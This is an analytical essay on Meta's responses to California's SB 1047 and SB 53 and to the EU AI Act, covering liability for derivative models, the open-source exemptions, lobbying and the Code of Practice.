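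Wiener answered the same objection in August, when Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, raised it. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he pointed to draft guidance that NIST had issued in July and to safety commitments that leading developers had made in Seoul in May. He argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with Meta's position in June that nobody can test for such risks. But a company that misjudges a voluntary threshold does not face action by the attorney general, so Meta had a reason to want more precision from a law.

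The August amendments addressed much of this objection. They removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Courts would consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models. There were still no settled benchmarks, but developers no longer had to guarantee a result they could not measure.

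Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The best-known of these was the shutdown requirement, which opponents called a kill switch. Nobody can shut down a model on someone else's computer, so a literal duty to do so would have banned open weights. The 5 June version of the bill already tried to avoid this by excluding models that people had obtained under a standard licence, without individual negotiation. The exclusion was hard to interpret, as the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out.

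The committee's simpler rewrite of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not add those words to the line about the covered model itself. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the two investment firms, Wiener (2024) wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. His reading was probably right, because the bill classed a downloaded copy as a derivative, but the wording was less clear than he claimed. The final text added the missing words, which fully met the objection.

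### Who would have answered for a stranger's changes

Sherman also argued that the bill would discourage releases of open models like Llama and so hurt the small companies that build on them. Wiener replied the same day: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were broadly true, but Wiener did not address Sherman's point, since a law can deter a large company from releasing open models without banning them.

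The bill would not have applied to any Llama model Meta had released by then. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024 and took roughly $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, 38 per cent of the bill's $10^{26}$ threshold. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold, which was a plausible next step for Meta. Newer designs use only some of their weights for each token, so they need much more data to reach it. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, would need roughly 400 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. Developers now also train heavily on text that their models generate, which adds to the total, but Meta's largest open model of 2026 may well have fallen outside a law that people expected to end such releases.

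Suppose Meta had published a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, using computing power that cost $200 million. A stranger then downloaded it, spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, and used it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The damage would exceed the bill's $500 million threshold, so it would be a critical harm if the model had conducted the attack or given precise instructions for it.

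Someone outside Meta who downloaded one of its models and misused it would have had no duties under SB 1047 unless they met the bill's definition of a developer. The bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model from the start, or who fine-tuned one with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The person who misused the model could still have faced prosecution and lawsuits under other laws, but the attorney general's case under SB 1047 would have been against Meta.

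If a stranger had downloaded a Meta model, fine-tuned it cheaply and used it in an attack, Meta could have argued that SB 1047 did not cover the modified copy. The bill's final definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This exclusion looks like a drafting accident, and it probably would not have saved Meta, because the unmodified copy that the stranger downloaded was a derivative too. Meta's protocol would also have had to address the possibility that someone would modify the model dangerously. The attorney general could therefore have argued that Meta's original release materially enabled the attack.

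Meta would not have been liable just because the attack happened. The attorney general would have had to show that Meta had broken one of its duties, for example by testing only the version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests when it knew that fine-tuning could remove the refusals. The penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, and damages might add far more. If Meta had had skilled attackers test a fine-tuned version and had found no serious ability to help with such an attack, it would have had a good defence.

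Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to modify Meta's model would have become a developer, with their own duties for the new model. Below that number of operations, a modified copy would have remained a derivative of Meta's model, however much it cost.

The committee's staff had already noticed how hard this would be for the original developer. They reported that OpenAI's models begin to change behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or around 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4's original training had reportedly used 13 trillion. Yet the bill made the developer responsible for modifications using up to nearly a third of the compute threshold for a covered model. The staff wrote of guaranteeing safety across that range, "It is not clear that this is possible." Their doubt supports Sherman's objection, even though the committee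 favoured the bill.

The change to a reasonable care standard helped Meta, since the bill no longer seemed to require a guarantee. But it also encouraged comparisons between Meta and developers of similarly powerful models, most of which were closed and therefore easier to police after release. A court might have compared Meta only with other publishers of weights, but Meta's lawyers could not have counted on that.

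Understanding AI argued that the derivative rules might lead Meta to stop publishing its largest models, and compared them to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. It also questioned whether Meta could defend itself by showing that a model's benefits outweighed its risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that any release the law stopped should have been stopped. His argument is convincing for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but less so for a model with ordinary risks that a cautious legal department keeps private because nobody knows how a court will apply a new law. The objection that the bill would deter releases therefore still applied after the amendments, though less strongly than in June.

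### Other opponents and the supporters

The AI Alliance, which Meta had co-founded, publicly opposed the bill in May, a month before Sherman's letter. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the Alliance's open letter argued, much as Meta did, that companies have little control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. The Alliance repeated its concerns after the legislature passed the amended bill, arguing that start-ups would come to depend more on closed systems.

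Investors opposed the bill more loudly. Andreessen Horowitz ran a public campaign, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator gathered more than 130 founders behind a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. That was false, because the June bill's perjury provision covered lies in a safety certification, not honest mistakes. Wiener removed the provision in August anyway. He also pointed out that people could already sue any developer, large or small, whose model contributed to their injuries. But he slightly understated the bill's reach when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, since an imminent threat was also enough.

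Some opponents had less to gain than Meta. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but feared that the bill as written would harm the open-source community. EleutherAI is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models. Mozilla warned in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large technology companies. Meta is one of those companies, so Mozilla was unlikely to be speaking on its behalf.

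The opposition in Congress came from Wiener's own party. Lofgren's letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 7 August, objected to the lack of standards and to the shutdown rule, though the second objection was already largely out of date. Later that month, the committee's Democrats described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and the available standards and tests as seriously underdeveloped. By then, eight Democratic members of California's delegation had come out against the bill.

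Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even though the bill failed.

Supporters of the bill included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and the youth group Encode Justice. Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google also signed a letter in favour, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. After the August amendments, its chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

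The best argument from the bill's supporters was that it mostly turned companies' existing promises into law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety rules, said that companies could not be trusted to follow their procedures when money and power were at stake. Wiener added that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would be under. Meta changed its policy on publishing its best models within about a year of the debate, which supports his point.

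### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost and size instead of the risks of their use. He argued that it would impose strict rules on large models even when they did something trivial, but none on smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

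Newsom's criticism overlaps with Meta's case. Meta had made a similar criticism of compute thresholds to NTIA, and Sherman's point about missing benchmarks is close to Newsom's demand for evidence. But Newsom's criticism could justify a broader law, because it implies that the state should regulate some small models too. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act, whereas Meta wanted federal legislation. Meta got the veto it wanted, but Newsom did not endorse its main argument, and his veto message does not mention open source.

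### SB 53 and Meta's spending on state elections

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate the most powerful models. Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law kept the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model they release, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

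According to Senator Wiener's office, SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Wiener had defended SB 1047 in the same way. TechCrunch's interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* notes that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harm, while SB 53 focuses on disclosure. (The article says "any harms", but SB 1047 covered only critical ones.) If the stranger in the earlier example attacked a power grid today, SB 53 would hold Meta responsible for breaking its published framework or making misleading statements about its risks, but would not make it pay for the damage.

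SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no duty to prevent harm from derivatives. Each developer writes its own framework, so the law does not depend on finished government benchmarks. These differences address most of Sherman's 2024 complaints. Meta responded much more favorably to SB 53, a much weaker law, than it had to SB 1047. It told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a step towards the balance it wanted between guardrails and innovation, though it still saw room for improvement.

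Meanwhile, Meta was preparing to influence who would write the next AI bill. In August 2025 it announced a political committee for California's state elections, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and gave it $20 million. In September it launched another, the American Technology Excellence Project, to back candidates in other states. By February 2026, The New York Times had reported that Meta budgeted $65 million for state races, starting in Texas and Illinois, with separate committees to support Republicans and Democrats.

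Not all of this money should be counted as spending on open weights. Meta announced the California committee less than a month after Zuckerberg warned that the company would be careful about what it open-sourced, and its next flagship model was closed. State rules on testing or liability would also apply to a closed model such as Muse Wonder, so Meta would have had reason to spend the money even if it had never released another open-weight model.

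## Meta and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its duties for model developers have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025. The Act exempts open-source models from some of them, so whether Meta is right to call Llama open source has legal consequences in the EU.

### What the Act requires

The duties fall on developers of "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task. As a working test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in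 SB 1047. The Commission's AI Office supervises all these models.

A chart from a law firm, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), divides the duties in much the same way as this table:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
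| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the reasoning behind the relief. Anyone can study a model whose weights, architecture and instructions are public, so there is less need for separate documentation. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two matters remain. The relief doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, because publishing a dangerous model makes it easier to inspect but doesn't make it safer.

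A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold carries no systemic risk. The duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer has to base its argument on the model's abilities, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

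Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly four times the threshold, so it does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, whatever its licence allows. Meta released it before August 2025 and so has until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then the model will be three years old and far behind the best models, so Meta would have a reasonable case for removing it from the systemic-risk class.

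The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 falls below the line. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

For this model and the smaller 8-billion-weight one, the licence decides whether Meta owes the documentation.

### Whether Llama's licence qualifies

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may require credit, or require others to share modified versions on similar terms. The European Commission (2025) lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of monthly users. The Commission does not name Llama, but Llama's licence has this restriction, with the threshold set at 700 million monthly users.

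Other licence terms are also a problem. Llama 3's licence barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve a competing language model, as ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes, though Meta relaxed this with Llama 3.1. The Commission accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate and don't single out particular users, so it might accept Meta's ban on using its models for weapons, but a cap based on a company's size has no such safety purpose.

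The Commission's reading is the more natural one, because the Act requires a licence that allows use, and under Llama's licence some companies need Meta's permission to use the models. Meta could reply that the cap affects only a few giant companies, and that everyone else can use Llama freely. It could also point out that the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which ultimately decides what the Act means.

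Losing the exemption would place a fairly small burden on Meta, and none of the added duties would stop it from publishing weights. For its smaller models, Meta would have to write documentation that a careful developer largely has already. The exemption also spares developers from appointing an EU representative, but this probably doesn't help Meta, which names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its newer models.

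The Act is also less strict than SB 1047 about changes that other people make to a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes responsible for the new version after using more than a third of the original training compute, or about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. The stranger who attacked a power grid in the earlier example would have used far less. Meta would still have to assess and reduce the risks of its own model, including foreseeable misuse. But the Act's penalties for model developers are fines, not damages like those California's attorney general could have sought under SB 1047.

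### The negotiations of 2023

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was stricter on open models than the final law. It exempted open-source AI components in general but expressly excluded "foundation models", the term then used for models like Llama. Negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on the present exemption in December 2023.

Meta lobbied during this period, but its requests are harder to trace than those of governments. Zuckerberg met Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, in California in June 2023. Breton said afterwards that they agreed on a risk-based approach, a phrase that can describe almost any version of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, which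 indicates how much access industry had but not what Meta asked for.

A week after Zuckerberg's meeting, more than 150 executives and researchers signed an open letter criticizing the Parliament's draft. They warned that strict rules for foundation models would drive companies out of Europe, and proposed broad principles and a specialist regulator instead. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, but most came from European companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus. They objected to the cost and liability the rules would create, and did not ask for special treatment of open weights. In November, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that includes Meta, also asked negotiators to keep the rules for foundation models light.

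The most detailed request on open source came from GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others, not from Meta. In July 2023, they asked legislators to set duties that small open projects could meet and to state clearly that posting code in a public repository does not count as selling a product. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France was also listening to Mistral, its leading AI start-up, which published open weights and wanted to avoid rules on the models themselves.

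Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December, the day before the final round of talks began. The timing brought useful publicity, but negotiators were already forming the compromise. After Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Marco Pancini, Meta's head of EU affairs, said that "openness is key" to innovation and competition in Europe. The exemption for smaller models fits that position, though there is little evidence that Meta secured it. Meta did not get an exemption for its largest models, which are the most likely to need one.

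### Multimodal models and the letter of September 2024

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The AI Act was about to enter into force, but Meta told Axios that its problem was data protection law. It wanted to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but had paused after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to in June. Meta still planned to offer the text-only models in Europe.

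The dispute was over training data, and a closed model trained on the same posts would have raised the same problem. Meta planned to release the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's. This suggests that the obstacle was more how regulators applied the law than how it was worded.

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025, and it covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model is multimodal. The restriction is a second reason why these licences fail the Commission's test, since the Commission's guidelines prohibit discrimination by country of origin even in security checks on users.

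The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains the model, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in Europe. Because this exception means Meta has not ruled out all use of the model in the EU, Meta may have duties under the Act. Under the guidelines, the original developer counts as the provider in such cases unless it has clearly ruled out all use of the model on the EU market, including inside other companies' products.

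On 19 September 2024, a week before the Llama 3.2 release, Zuckerberg, LeCun and the heads of Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and other companies published an open letter that Meta had organised. They warned that Europe would miss out on open models and on multimodal ones, and asked for quick, consistent decisions that would let companies train AI on European data. They were therefore using the prospect of open models to argue for changing data protection law.

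The main answer came from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. In December 2024 it said that a company may be able to rely on its "legitimate interest" to train a model on personal data, after weighing that interest against people's rights. Meta resumed training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 and let users opt out. It thus got much of what it had wanted without a change in the law, but it did not give developers in the EU open multimodal Llama models in return.

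### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model developers only in general terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for the Commission, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the code is a straightforward way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Eight days later, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign. He complained that the code brought "legal uncertainties" and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

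Kaplan criticized regulation in general and did not claim that the code would prevent Meta from publishing weights. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* quotes more of his statement, in which he cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. He argued that overreach would hold back advanced AI in Europe and harm companies building on it.

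He had a point about scope, since the code calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in outside evaluators in many cases, while the Act requires testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. But the uncertainty argument is weak, because a company that refuses to sign the optional code must still meet the duties behind it, with less guidance on how to do so. Meta may have had a more practical worry, that further promises on copyright might help people suing it. French publishers and authors had sued it that March over its training data.

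The Commission refused to pause the Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the Commission had also turned down a request from European AI companies, including Mistral, for a two-year delay. Mistral then signed the code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Several of these companies publish model weights, and OpenAI released two open-weight models within days of signing, so the code is evidently compatible with at least some open releases.

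Meta has the same duties as the code's signatories but must prove its compliance another way. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information and for access to test their models. Signatories may get smaller fines if they break the rules.

### Enforcement and the Muse models

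The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers during their first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says officials can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion.

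Industry's campaign for delay had more success with other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not change model developers' duties or deadlines, so Meta gained no extra time for Llama or Muse.

Meta released Muse Spark in Europe without the delay it had imposed on multimodal Llama. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the EU release date as 8 April 2026, the day Meta unveiled the model, and lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among its training data. It confirms that Meta had still not signed the code. Muse Spark was a closed model, which shows again that the earlier dispute did not depend on open weights.

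*GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave Meta's summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Many summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the code, got the same grade for usefulness and a C or C+ for transparency. The best grades went to much smaller European projects. Meta refused to sign the code, but its disclosures are not much worse than its main rivals', at least on this duty. According to the survey, the AI Office is investigating whether developers' summaries comply with the Act.

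Muse Glimmer is the Muse model most likely to qualify for the open-source exemption. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the Commission's test, and with 30 billion weights, it would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Meta can sell access to other models without losing Glimmer's exemption, as long as Glimmer stays free.

Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify. Meta says that its terms "allow many developers to use the model for free", but under the guidelines a licence does not qualify if it charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. The model may also carry systemic risk. With 42 billion active weights, it would cross the threshold for training compute at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's summary for Muse Spark lists more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, images and video, and audio. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on at least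 that much, it reached at least three quarters of the threshold before counting later stages of training, such as practice on coding tasks. The model is probably near or above the threshold, but Meta's announcement gives no figure for compute.

When Meta released these weights in October, Alexandr Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the Act's exemption is built around this split. This is only partly right. The exemption does favour small, freely licensed models like Glimmer, but a developer gains nothing under the Act by keeping a systemic-risk model closed, since the duties are the same either way. Publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would therefore reduce Meta's obligations only if the model fell outside the systemic-risk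 class, which is unlikely for what Meta calls its most capable series.

The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. Meta could do either for Muse Wonder, but a recall of Muse Spark Open would not affect copies people have already downloaded.
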